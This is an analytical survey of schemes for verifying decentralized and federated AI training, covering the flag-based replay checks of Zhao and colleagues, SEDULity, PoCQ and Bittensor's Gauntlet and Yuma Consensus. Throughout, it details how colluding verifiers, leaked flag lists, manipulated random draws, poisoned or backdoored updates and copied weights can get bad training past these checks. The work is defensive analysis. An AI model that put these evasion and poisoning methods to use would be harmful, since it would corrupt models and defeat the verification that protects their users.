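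The paper gives the average amount of computation as 1.1 replays instead of 1.2, apparently because of an algebra error. Its timings fit 1.2, since checking 5% of an honest run took each verifier 6.1% of the training time, close to the expected 6% (5% × 1.2).

The payments reward verifiers for finding flags, but do not reliably reward them for checking a stage where the trainer cheated. On such a bad stage, neither of the seeds an honest verifier tries works, so it in effect reports F₁ or F₂ at random. The majority earns 12 and the minority loses 24. A given verifier is in the majority 11 times in 16, so it receives 0.75 on average, which is 1.25 less than its two replays cost. Honest checking therefore pays only while cheating is rare. With these numbers, the paper's guarantee holds if fewer than about 3% of trainers cheat.

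### How partial collusion weakens the check

A trainer can disguise a bad stage by listing it as a flag. It says F₁, for example, and hopes that at least three verifiers will happen to report F₁. With five honest verifiers, the panel catches it if no more than two of them do:

(1 + 5 + 10) / 2⁵ = 1/2

If one verifier colludes, it reports whatever is on the list, and the trainer needs only two more votes from the other four. The panel catches the trainer if at most one of those four agrees with the list, which has a chance of (1 + 4)/2⁴ = 5/16. With two colluders, all three honest verifiers must disagree with the list, and the chance is 1/2³ = 1/8. With three colluders, the chance is zero.

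Zhao and colleagues conclude that one colluder requires checking 60% more stages and two require checking 300% more. These increases come from dividing 1/2 by 5/16 and by 1/8, and they understate the extra checking needed to stop a run in which every stage is bad and disguised. If the panel catches each such stage with probability κ, the run passes α checks with probability (1 − κ)^α. The last column gives the smallest α that brings this probability below 0.1%.

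| Colluders among five | Chance of catching a disguised stage | Stages needed, scaling up from 10 as the paper does | Stages needed, exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5/16 | 16 | 19 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 40 | 52 |
| 3 | 0 | – | no number is enough |

The real increases are 90% and 420%. But a trainer cannot disguise a whole run this way, because the protocol fixes the number of flags. If a fifth of the stages are flagged, the trainer has to list the other four fifths as normal. A bad stage listed as normal cannot get three votes unless three verifiers collude, so a panel with only two colluders always catches it. Checking four stages is then enough to stop a wholly bad run.

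The trainer does better by working honestly on 800 of 1,000 stages and faking only the 200 it lists as flags. If the panel checks 50 stages, this run passes about 0.5% of the time with an honest panel, 4% with one colluder and 28% with two. A trainer that only wants its fee still loses money on average this way. With two colluders, a fee of twice the training cost and no deposit, it earns an average of 0.28 × 2 = 0.56 times the training cost and spends 0.8 times, so it loses about a quarter of the training cost. An honest trainer makes a profit equal to the training cost.

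With a deposit, far fewer checked stages are enough to deter cheating. If no other trainer competes for the fee, the paper's theorems guarantee that honesty pays best with 31 checked stages and no deposit, or 122 if two verifiers collude. With a deposit equal to the fee, these numbers fall to 2 and 5.

A trainer with an outside reason to corrupt the model may need only one bad stage. Checking 50 of 1,000 stages usually misses it, so even an honest panel catches it only 2.5% of the time, and a panel with two colluders about 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave a full solution to future work. In an appendix, they suggest publishing a compressed summary of the parameters after each stage so that verifiers can check unusually large changes first, but this would not expose damage done in small steps.

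All these figures take the number of colluders as given. The appendix lets any verifier join a check until five have signed up, so the odds of drawing a corrupted panel at random do not apply. A trainer with three accounts could take three of the five places first.

### Experiments on two small models

Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on two standard image tasks, recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) and sorting small colour photographs (CIFAR). They ran both on one computer with an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Each run had 1,000 stages, and each stage was one pass through the data. Five verifiers checked between 1 and 50 stages. The fee was twice the cost of training, and the trainer posted no deposit.

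The researchers tried six kinds of cheating by the trainer. Five of them, such as submitting a stolen model or random parameters, corrupted every stage and never succeeded. In the sixth, the trainer did part of the work honestly. The panel caught almost all of these runs when it checked 50 stages. When it checked 10 or more, a cheating trainer lost money unless it did at least 90% of the work honestly. Without competition from other trainers, a trainer earned the most by doing all the work honestly, even when the panel checked only one stage.

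Training took about 46 minutes, and each verifier took under 3 minutes to check 50 stages. Together, the five verifiers used about 30% as much computation as the training. With the reward used above, 12 replays per flag, their pay would be about 60% of the training cost.

Each verifier also had to download 333 MB for the digit model, which has 52 MB of parameters, and 658 MB for the photograph model, which has 163 MB. A verifier checking a modern language model would have to download far more. None of the six attacks involved a colluding verifier, so the collusion figures come only from calculation.

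### If the trainer reveals the flags

The flags test a verifier only while it doesn't know where they are, and the trainer always knows. The trainer can send a verifier its list of flags, and the verifier can confirm the list is genuine by comparing its fingerprint with the published one. The verifier can then send correct reports without replaying anything. In the example above, it keeps 2.4 per stage instead of 1.2, so the trainer can use the list as a bribe without paying anything.

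If three of the five verifiers accept the list, the trainer can fake the whole run, and the two honest verifiers lose 24 whenever their reports differ from the others'. If all five have the list and each expects the rest to use it, each earns the most by using it too. As in the theorem, a verifier with the list can give the right answer without doing the work, so it gains nothing by checking.

Zhao and colleagues' proof that honest checking pays assumes an honest trainer and at most two colluding verifiers. A trainer that leaks its flags violates the first assumption, even if it trains every stage correctly. Zhao and colleagues do not consider such a leak in the main text or the appendices.

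TrueBit has a partial defence against leaks. Its solver, the party that does the computation, also knows when an error is planted, but the jackpot for reporting the error shrinks as more people claim it. Two claimants each get half the full jackpot and three each get a quarter, so a verifier gains nothing by claiming it under several names. Zhao and colleagues pay every verifier in full for the same flag. Splitting the reward would make a leak less valuable, but it would also cut honest verifiers' pay, because all five are supposed to find the same flags.

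*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces the planted errors with a proof that each participant did the work itself. The participant combines a snapshot of every step with a private secret, publishes a fingerprint of the whole set, and reveals one snapshot chosen at random. Someone who knows only the final answer cannot do this. A trainer could still pass on the snapshots, but in training each one may be as large as the model, so the trainer would have to leak far more data than a short list.

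Another remedy is to let anyone who publishes the flag list early take the trainer's deposit. The published fingerprint would prove that the list is real. This makes it risky for the trainer to offer the list to strangers, but doesn't stop it from sharing the list with its own accounts.

### The last verifier can choose the sample

A verifier can also manipulate the five random numbers that select the stages. In the pseudocode, the verifiers publish these numbers without committing to them first, so whoever publishes last can see the other four and try different values until the sample misses the bad stages.

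If 50 of 1,000 stages are bad and the panel checks 50, a random sample misses all the bad ones about 7% of the time, so the last verifier needs about 14 attempts on average to get such a sample. If 200 are bad, it needs roughly 100,000 attempts, but each is only a quick calculation and requires no training. One colluder can therefore defeat four honest verifiers, although the collusion figures give such a panel a 5/16 chance of catching each disguised stage. The appendix also suggests selecting the stages from the verifiers' identities, but then the last verifier to join could choose among many accounts.

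The standard remedy is commit-reveal, in which everybody commits to a number before anyone reveals one. This leaves a smaller problem, which *RANDGENER* (2023), a proposal for generating shared random numbers, calls a last-revealer attack. A colluder who reveals last already knows what the result will be and can withhold its number. If the others continue without that number, the colluder has two samples to choose from. In the example with 50 bad stages, its chance of avoiding them rises from 7% to 14%. Two colluders who both wait until the end have four samples and a chance of about 26%.

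Deposits can make it expensive for participants to refuse to reveal their numbers. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) adds a second layer of commitments that randomises the order in which participants reveal. A colluder then can't count on revealing last, though in a group of five it still will one time in five.

Other designs use a delay function, a calculation that takes a known minimum time however many computers work on it. If somebody withholds a number, the others can recover it by doing the slow calculation. *RANDGENER* notes that the person who withheld the number still learns the result before everyone else. This matters less for checking a training run, because the trainer has already committed to its parameters and can't change them after learning the result early. OVIG avoids the problem because it selects stages using a public value that doesn't come from its verifiers.

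### SEDULity

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, December 2025), a later system, avoids the shared draw by having each verifier choose its own stages, so a colluder can waste only its own checks. Participants post deposits and cannot choose their roles. The hash of a block sorts them into groups, which in the simulations have 20 trainers and five verifiers each. Every trainer gets a different task, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' scheme several trainers may race to finish the same task, and all but the winner waste their work.

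Cao and colleagues keep the flags but settle disagreements by replay instead of a vote among guesses. If a verifier's report differs from the trainer's list, the other verifiers in the group replay the stage with the seed on the list. The trainer cheated if the result does not match, and otherwise the verifier did not do its work.

This makes each honest check more effective. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, five verifiers, two of them colluding, must each check 52 stages, or 260 in all, to bring the chance that a run of disguised bad stages passes below 0.1%. In SEDULity, a group of the same size needs 20 checks, four per verifier. The three honest verifiers check 12 different stages between them, and each check has a separate one-half chance of catching the trainer. This assumes that the group's honest majority confirms what one member finds.

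Cao and colleagues also calculate the penalty needed to keep a trainer honest. If one verifier checks α stages, the penalty must be at least 1/(2^α − 1) of the fee for the task, which is a third for two stages and about 3% for five. They tested the system only by simulating 1,000 participants, without any actual training. A 5% penalty was enough in the simulation when the group checked five stages per task.

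The trainer still chooses the flags and publishes a fingerprint of the list, so it can leak them just as before. It might also take over a group by registering many accounts while few others are joining. Cao and colleagues reply that this would tie up a large sum in deposits and that nobody can predict how the block hash will sort the accounts. But the system refunds a deposit if nobody reports misbehaviour, and a group full of accomplices would report none, so the attacker could reuse its money on the next group.

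## Verifiers publish the evidence behind each vote (PoCQ)

OVIG and the flag scheme of Zhao and colleagues both depend on replay, so their verifiers need the training data. Verifiers do not have that data in federated learning, where several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model together. In each of many rounds, every hospital trains the current version on its own records and shares only its update, and the group averages the updates into a new version. Because patient records never leave the hospital, nobody else can rerun the training that produced its update.

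A verifier can instead test the update on its own data. *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif et al., 2021) proposes such a system, called VBFL. Each verifier trains the shared model for one pass over its own data and measures the resulting accuracy. It votes against any submitted model whose accuracy is lower by more than a set margin (8 percentage points in the paper's tests). Because the verifier's training data is private, a colluding verifier can claim any result.

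Verifiers could also share one test set. In *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the customer supplies it, so honest verifiers who test the same update get the same result. But hospitals may have no labelled records they can share.

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, preprint, June 2026) describes Proof of Contribution Quality, in which verifiers compare the updates with one another and publish the numbers behind each vote. The method needs no test data.

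### One round of PoCQ

Each trainer first publishes a fingerprint of its update and a norm profile. The profile lists the overall size of the change to each of the network's weight matrices, the large tables that hold most of its parameters. To calculate each size, the trainer squares every change in the matrix, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The network in the experiments had four matrices, so its profile summarises about 1.66 million changes in four numbers.

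Trainers send their updates only after the commitments close, so no trainer can adapt its update to the others in the same round. The verifiers check each update against its fingerprint and profile. A trainer that resubmits an old update or copies another trainer's is caught because the same fingerprint appears twice in the public record.

The participants verify one another. A fixed calculation on the previous block's hash assigns each trainer four to six verifiers, and anyone can repeat that calculation.

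A verifier's reference is its own update plus the others it has received, leaving out the one it is judging. It makes two comparisons. For each weight matrix ℓ, it computes

r_ℓ = p_ℓ / m_ℓ

where p_ℓ is the size of the trainer's change and m_ℓ the median size in the reference. A ratio above 2.5 or below 0.1 counts as abnormal, and the update fails if at least two of the four are abnormal. The rule tolerates one because a hospital with unusual patients may honestly differ in one matrix.

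The second comparison concerns direction. The verifier takes the median of the reference updates, parameter by parameter, to get a typical update d, and computes the cosine similarity

φ = (Δw · d) / (‖Δw‖ ‖d‖)

where Δw is the trainer's update. The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. An update fails below −0.1. This test is necessary because a trainer can reverse the sign of every change without altering any of the sizes.

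The verifier then signs and publishes its vote with the four ratios and the cosine. An update passes if the verifiers who approve it hold more than half of the panel's total reputation. A participant's reputation starts at 0.5 and rises or falls each round, depending on whether the panel accepts its own update. A colluder that trains honestly can therefore keep its full voting weight.

Penalties depend on the strength of the evidence. PoCQ permanently removes a participant whose published record proves a violation, such as a vote that contradicts the participant's own numbers. Failing the comparisons doesn't prove a violation, since honest participants with unusual data sometimes fail too. Repeated failures lower a participant's reputation. If it falls below 0.1, PoCQ suspends the participant for five rounds, then for 10, 20 and 40 rounds if it happens again. Finally, a lottery weighted by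 reputation picks a leader to combine the accepted updates and write the next block.

### Recomputing a vote

In this invented example, a verifier holds its own update and those of hospitals A and B, and must judge a fourth hospital, the trainer.

| Size of change | Matrix 1 | Matrix 2 | Matrix 3 | Matrix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own update | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Hospital A | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
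| Hospital B | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Median of these three | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Trainer | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Ratio to the median | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.2 |

Two ratios are above 2.5, so the verifier has to reject the update. If it publishes these ratios but votes to accept, its vote contradicts them. If it changes the 3.0 and 3.5 to 1.1, anyone can detect the change by looking up the four profiles, confirming from the block hash which updates the verifier held, and redoing the division. The signature shows who published the false figures.

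Suppose the trainer computes an honest update and reverses every sign. All four ratios look normal, but the cosine falls from, say, 0.3 to −0.3. A colluding verifier publishes 0.3 and accepts. Outsiders can confirm the ratios, but they can't compute the cosine because they don't have the full updates. The other panel members publish their own cosines, but each uses a different reference, so the cosines can differ even if nobody lied.

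PoCQ settles disputes about direction through challenges. A challenged verifier must disclose the updates it used, and the earlier fingerprints prevent it from substituting others. Only a rejected trainer may issue a challenge, and only over its own update, so an honest trainer can expose a false rejection but nobody can challenge a false approval. Allowing any panel member to challenge an approval would help, though participants would have to disclose more of their updates.

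Even the ratios depend on at least one panel member being honest, because the trainer supplies the profile. If the whole panel colludes, it can accept a profile that does not match the update, and outsiders who recompute the ratios will get the same false figures. One honest member could prove the mismatch by disclosing the update. The leader might also notice it, but Abed and colleagues do not explain how the leader gets the accepted updates or whether it checks them again.

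### Tests on tissue images

Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colon tissue in nine classes. They simulated 50 rounds with 20 participants, four of whom were attackers. They used two settings, one where all participants had similar data and one where the mix of tissue types varied between participants.

Two of the five attacks, adding random noise to an update and reversing its signs, used no information about other participants. The other three, LIE, Min-Max and Fang, used all the honest updates of the round to build a harmful one that looked normal. A real attacker in PoCQ would see only a few of those updates, so these three attacks were stronger than the protocol would allow.

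The comparison systems were VBFL and LBFL. In both, verifiers also retrain, and a trainer's standing depends partly on how much data it claims to have. Precision is the share of excluded updates that were bad. The figures are averages over the five attacks.

| | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dissimilar data** | | | |
| Precision | 58% | 39% | 18% |
| Bad updates excluded | 39% | 29% | 58% |
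| Honest updates excluded | 1.1% | 7.7% | 76.5% |
| **Similar data** | | | |
| Precision | 88% | 17% | 29% |
| Bad updates excluded | 41% | 34% | 62% |
| Honest updates excluded | 0.2% | 35.7% | 45.6% |

PoCQ's advantage is that it rarely excludes honest work, but it lets through about 60% of the bad updates. The rate varies widely by type of update. With dissimilar data, PoCQ excluded 93% of the noisy updates and 91% of the reversed ones, but only 7.5% of the Fang updates, 5% of the Min-Max updates and none of the LIE updates.

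The effect on the finished model was modest. Accuracy with dissimilar data, averaged over the results under attack and the run without attackers, was 76.8% for PoCQ, 76.1% for VBFL, 71.0% for LBFL and 74.9% with no defence. The experiments included no test for backdoors.

Validation took each PoCQ verifier 125 milliseconds per round, compared with 253 for LBFL and 1,530 for VBFL. Signatures take longer in PoCQ, so its total of 296 milliseconds is close to LBFL's 308. PoCQ's total added about 8% to the time participants spent on training.

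### Only false rejections were tested

In the collusion tests, three, six or nine of the 20 participants tried to damage competitors by voting against every update they were assigned, which is known as bad-mouthing. PoCQ removed all the bad-mouthers and no honest participants, and accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%. The evidence against each bad-mouther was a vote that did not match the published values. Abed and colleagues do not report testing the challenge procedure.

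Another experiment combined six bad-mouthers with four trainers who used the Fang attack. PoCQ removed all six bad-mouthers but none of the four attackers, and it mistakenly suspended four honest participants. This left the four attackers among ten active participants instead of 20, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

The experiments show that PoCQ can catch verifiers who falsely reject good work, but none included a verifier who approved a bad update, which is the form of collusion that matters most here. Judging by the design alone, PoCQ should catch false approvals that rely on lies about the ratios, but not those that rely on lies about the cosine.

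Chen and colleagues came closer to testing false approvals. In one VBFL experiment, malicious verifiers reversed all their votes, approving bad updates and rejecting good ones, and accuracy barely changed. But the experiment could not produce a colluding majority that approved a colluder's update, because only three of the 20 devices were malicious and each round had five verifiers. If all three served as verifiers, they had a majority, but no accomplice was left to train a bad update for them to approve.

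*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020) simulated colluding committee members who deliberately gave bad updates random high scores, for example between 90% and 100%. The system uses the median of the committee's scores, which a minority cannot change much. It withstood a larger share of malicious participants than the two methods it was compared with. However, the bad updates contained only random noise, which is the easiest kind to detect.

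### An honest vote can still pass a harmful update

Recomputing a vote proves that the verifier applied the rule, but not that the update is harmless. The LIE updates had an average cosine of 0.69, while honest updates in the same runs averaged 0.23. An honest verifier would approve such an update, and anyone who repeated the calculation would agree, so a trainer that can build these updates doesn't need to bribe verifiers.

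The rule also depends on most of the reference being honest. Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ with increasing numbers of sign-reversing attackers. It still reached 77.6% accuracy with eight attackers out of 20. With ten, the reversed updates dominated the median, so PoCQ excluded 96% of the honest updates and accuracy fell to 13.2%. Verifiers who followed the rule exactly would have published correct evidence for those rejections.

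A passing vote also does not show that any training took place. PoCQ detected all four participants who submitted exact copies of another trainer's update, but none of the four who submitted slightly altered copies. Because trainers commit before they reveal anything, copying a current update would probably require the other trainer's help.

### Public or secret panels

Public assignment lets outsiders check the evidence. They need to know whose updates a verifier held to recompute its ratios, and the verifier can't deny that it was assigned to a trainer. But the trainer also learns early which verifiers to approach, because the previous block fixes the panel before the round begins. It can offer bribes while it trains, or wait for a round in which its panel happens to be friendly.

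Suppose four of the 20 participants collude, and every trainer gets a fair draw of five verifiers with equal reputation. When one of the four trains, there is about a 1% chance that the other three are all on its panel and so control the vote. Over 50 rounds, the group can expect to control about two panels. If eight collude, each colluding trainer has a 24% chance in each round of getting a panel that the group controls.

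*Blockchain Scalability and Security* (2022) requires that attackers find it hard to steer the choice of a committee. PoCQ may not meet this requirement either. Each block contains a timestamp, so a dishonest leader could try different timestamps until the hash selected a panel that would favor an accomplice. In the example with four colluders, this would take about 100 quick attempts for a particular trainer. Abed and colleagues describe no safeguard against this. Drawing the panel the way OVIG selects intervals would deal with both problems.

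Assigning verifiers secretly protects them from being approached. *SoK* (2023), a survey of consensus protocols, describes how participants in the blockchain Algorand use a verifiable random function to find out privately whether they are on a committee. *A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023) uses the same method for committees that check a model's outputs. In DICE, committee members reveal themselves only when they submit results. If the task's input then changes, the system draws a new committee, because the old one is no longer secret. Lin and colleagues allow for collusion between trainers and verifiers but assume honest verifiers hold more than two thirds of the deposits.

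Secrecy can't stop a verifier from revealing itself to a briber and selling proof of its seat and its vote. *Accord* (2026), which describes a system of paid juries, points out that before the votes are opened, a juror can show the briber its vote and the secret random number it mixed into the fingerprint. Nobody can get that proof without the juror's help, so secrecy does stop outsiders from reading or copying votes.

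*Secret Quorums* (2024) proposes a compromise in which the pool of candidates is public, but each candidate learns privately whether it has been selected. A selected candidate's proof shows that some member of the pool was entitled to vote without revealing which one. PoCQ could not simply adopt this because its trainers send their updates directly to their verifiers, its ratios can be recomputed only if everyone knows which updates the verifier held, and it penalizes named participants.

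## Verifiers weighted by stake score the trainers (Bittensor)

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. Strangers have used it to train a large language model for real money, whereas PoCQ has run only in simulation. Verifiers lock up the network's currency, TAO, as stake, and their scores count in proportion to it. Other holders can add their TAO to a verifier's stake in return for part of the verifier's earnings. Work takes place in subnets, separate markets that each pay for one kind of task under rules written by the subnet's creator.

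A subnet called Templar finished training Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, in March 2026. Anyone could join without approval, and at least 70 trainers did, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre. Each trainer needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. *Templar's Exit*, a post on the blog Own Your Mind, puts the price of eight at $240,000 to $320,000.

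### How Gauntlet scores an update

In each round of training, every trainer started from the same shared model, trained for about 20 minutes, compressed the resulting update and uploaded it to cloud storage that other participants could read. A scoring system called Gauntlet then selected up to 20 updates to average into the shared model.

Gauntlet does not replay the training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, wanted trainers to be free to improve on the standard procedure, for example by processing more data, and a replay would reject such improvements. Instead, a verifier measures the loss on a small batch of text before and after applying the update:

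score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

where θ stands for the shared model's parameters, Δ for the update, β for a small step size and L for the loss on the batch. If the update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.495, it scores 0.005.

These scores vary from round to round, and a verifier has time to test only a few trainers in each. In an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, each verifier tested five per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the trainers tested together and feeds the ranking into a rating system like those used for competitive games.

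Because trainers can read each other's uploads, they might copy an update instead of computing one. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each trainer its own text in every round. The verifier scores the trainer's update on that text and again on random text. An update should help more with the text it was trained on, so a copied update should show no advantage on the copier's assigned text. The verifier records +1 or −1 for each comparison and multiplies the trainer's rating by the running average, which stays near zero for a copier.

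Quicker checks cover more trainers. They test whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the trainer's copy of the model has drifted from the verifier's. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its starting value.

Gauntlet pays trainers in proportion to the square of the amount by which their score exceeds the lowest score. A trainer ten points above the lowest gets 100 shares, while ten trainers each one point above it get only ten shares in total. This discourages a trainer from splitting its chips among Sybil identities.

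A backdoor may hardly affect the loss on a random batch, so a harmful update can still score well. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a harmful update could get into the model before the trainer's rating falls. To limit the damage, Gauntlet rescales the updates so that none can dominate the average because of its size.

In the 2025 simulations, Gauntlet gave a higher rating to a trainer that used twice as much data and a lower one to a trainer that had fallen three rounds behind. The simulations did not include a malicious trainer colluding with a verifier. During the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 trainers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted, but Lidin and colleagues do not say how many of the others were trying to cheat.

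### From scores to payments

Bittensor combines the scores of several verifiers through a procedure called Yuma Consensus. According to the documentation page *Yuma Consensus*, the procedure is for work whose quality honest verifiers may judge differently. With such work, a coalition can inflate an accomplice's score and pass it off as a difference of opinion. *PoGO* (2025), which proposes a rival scheme based on cryptographic fingerprints, raises the same danger about Bittensor's early design, in which participants rated one another.

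Each verifier i publishes a list of weights W_ij, one for each trainer j, which add up to 1. Let S_i be the verifier's share of the total stake. For each trainer, the system finds the consensus weight C_j, the largest weight that verifiers with at least half of the stake support:

C_j = the largest w for which Σ S_i ≥ 0.5, summed over verifiers with W_ij ≥ w

This is a median weighted by stake. The system then clips the weights, which means that it lowers any weight above C_j to C_j and leaves the rest alone. A trainer's pay is proportional to

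R_j = Σ S_i · min(W_ij, C_j)

Verifiers earn money through bonds, which work like shares in the trainers they support. A verifier's bond in trainer j is the fraction of R_j that it contributed:

B_ij = S_i · min(W_ij, C_j) / R_j

If trainer j receives a share I_j of all trainers' pay, verifier i receives a share Σ_j B_ij · I_j of all verifiers' pay, where B_ij is its bond in trainer j. To prevent sudden changes, each update moves the bonds only a tenth of the way towards their new values. A verifier that overrates a trainer gains no extra bond in that trainer and has less weight left for the trainers that the majority supports. These formulas assume the default penalty, which subnets can soften.

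### An example with four verifiers

Suppose verifier A holds 40% of the stake, B 20%, C 25% and D 15%. Trainer X does good work and trainer Y submits bad updates. Honest verifiers give X a weight of 0.9 and Y 0.1. Colluding verifiers give X 0.2 and Y 0.8.

| | C and D collude (40%) | B, C and D collude (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus weight for X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Consensus weight for Y | 0.1 | 0.8 |
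| Y's share of trainers' pay | 14% | 72% |
| Colluders' share of verifiers' pay | 17% | 83% |
| Honest verifiers' share of verifiers' pay | 83% | 17% |

If only C and D collude, their 40% of the stake supports a weight of 0.8 for Y, so the system clips that weight to 0.1. Y gets 14% of the trainers' pay, instead of the 38% it would get without clipping. C and D earn only 17% of the verifiers' pay.

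If B joins C and D, the weight of 0.8 has 60% support, so it is not clipped. The system instead clips A's honest weight for X from 0.9 to 0.2. A earns 17% on its 40% of the stake, the same penalty that C and D received before, because the formulas do not account for whether the minority is honest.

B earns about 28% of the verifiers' pay in both cases. Once its bonds have adjusted, changing sides costs it nothing unless TAO loses value, so even a small bribe could be enough if B trusts the other two to keep their word. Failed collusion is not very expensive either, because the formulas reduce an outvoted verifier's pay but leave its stake untouched.

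A minority can also grow into a majority, because verifiers can add their earnings to their stake. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them verifiers, in which honest verifiers held 60% of the stake. If each side's verifiers agreed exactly with each other, the honest side had to do 60% of the useful work to keep its share. If their weights varied widely, as they sometimes do in practice, the honest side had to do 73%, because inflated scores were harder to tell from ordinary disagreement. Bittensor therefore warns that a coalition with 40% of the stake that does 30% of the useful work could eventually take over.

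### One verifier selects the updates

Yuma Consensus determines who gets paid, but a separate rule determines which updates enter the model. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the verifier with the largest stake publishes the list of top trainers and supplies the checkpoints that newcomers start from. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and say later versions could decentralise it. The 2026 report also describes a single verifier selecting the updates.

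In the example, a trainer that wants to plant a backdoor would therefore need to bribe only A, which holds 40% of the stake. The other participants have a reason to follow A's list even if they distrust it, because a trainer loses points when its model drifts from the verifier's.

Honest verifiers could download a suspicious update, repeat the loss test and give the trainer a low weight, which might reduce its pay. But the 2025 paper describes no way for them to remove the update from the model. Unlike PoCQ, the system it describes also does not require verifiers to publish the loss measurements behind their scores, so an outsider would have to repeat the test to challenge a score.

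### Who holds the stake

How hard it is to form a majority depends on how many people hold the stake. Lui and Sun (2025) measured this in *Bittensor Protocol*, using daily records of 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Both work at FLock.io, another blockchain AI company.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could form a majority (fewer than ten in a subnet of 1,000). Larger and older subnets were generally less concentrated.

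The count of wallets includes trainers, many of whom hold little stake, so it overstates how unequal the verifiers are. Among verifiers alone, the richest 1% still held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. One person may also control several wallets (Sybil identities), so the number of people needed may be even smaller than the number of wallets.

The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Covenant-72B's training began about seven months later, so the figures do not describe the verifiers who scored that run.

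Lui and Sun also found that verifiers' pay followed their stake much more closely than their agreement with the consensus. They propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile of stake across wallets. On their data, the cap would increase the number of wallets a coalition needs to form a majority. A rich holder could get around the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets.

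### Copying other verifiers' scores

Yuma Consensus pays verifiers for agreeing with each other, which they can do without testing anything. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation that developed the network, reports that some verifiers copied others' weights and earned at least as much as those who did the work.

Copiers can earn more than honest verifiers because honest measurements scatter around the consensus. The system clips weights that are too high, and weights that are too low produce smaller bonds. A verifier that reports the consensus avoids both losses. A list of weights contains more information than the pass-or-fail reports in the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, but the extra information does not solve the verifier's dilemma if a lazy verifier can copy the list from the blockchain.

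Copying can also help a coalition keep control of the consensus. Suppose that B copies the previous consensus, and A goes offline for one round. C and D then hold two thirds of the active stake and set the consensus. When A returns, B is copying the colluders' weights without having been bribed, so those weights have the support of 60% of the stake and remain the consensus.

Opentensor counters copying by concealing the weights through commit-reveal and delaying the reveal, so a copier has only old weights to use. This hurts the copier only if the trainers' relative quality changes during the delay.

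Opentensor tested the idea on about two days of records from 30 subnets, adding an imaginary copier with 5% of the stake. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay reduced the copier's earnings per unit of stake below those of the median verifier. The delay needed ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours. Opentensor found no delay that worked in the other ten. Long delays also slow the discovery of good new trainers, who may lose their place before verifiers give them enough weight.

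A copier that stops copying can still lend its stake to an honest verifier, which by default keeps 18% of the earnings as commission. Copying is therefore more profitable than lending unless it earns less than 82% of what the median verifier does, and it never fell that low on any subnet. The comparison with the median verifier also leaves out the cost of testing, which copiers avoid. On five subnets, the copier still earned about 95% as much as the median verifier, so copying was more profitable than honest testing if testing cost more than about 5% of a verifier's income.

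Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposes varying the speed at which bonds adjust, to reduce the pay of verifiers who act on late information. In its simulation, this cut the copier's pay by about a quarter when a trainer's performance changed sharply. After a small change, the copier did slightly worse than under the old rule at first, but better from the eighth round on.

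Concealing the weights stops verifiers from copying those of strangers, but colluders can send each other their weights before anyone publishes a fingerprint. To counter collusion, Opentensor suggests occasional tests with known answers, much like TrueBit's planted errors, but leaves them to future work.

### Covenant AI leaves the network

Covenant AI, the company that ran Templar and two other subnets, announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. In a statement reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), it accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a system that is supposed to have no central authority. Steeves and Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, had both worked on the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

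Covenant AI claimed that Steeves had suspended its subnets' emissions, the newly created TAO that pays their participants. It also accused him of taking away its moderation rights in community channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and pressuring it by conspicuously selling its tokens. Steeves replied the next day that he cannot suspend emissions and had not forced the company out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He later apologised for holders' losses but still denied that the network was centralised, as MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026) reported.

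The departure, the public statements and a fall of about 15% in the price of TAO are documented. The accusations against Steeves had no independent confirmation when the German news site BTC-ECHO covered them in *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*. The owners of several other subnets publicly rejected Dare's account, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. Some critics called the departure a "rug pull", in which insiders cash out and abandon a project, but that is also only an allegation. None of Covenant AI's four accusations concerned verifiers who passed bad updates.

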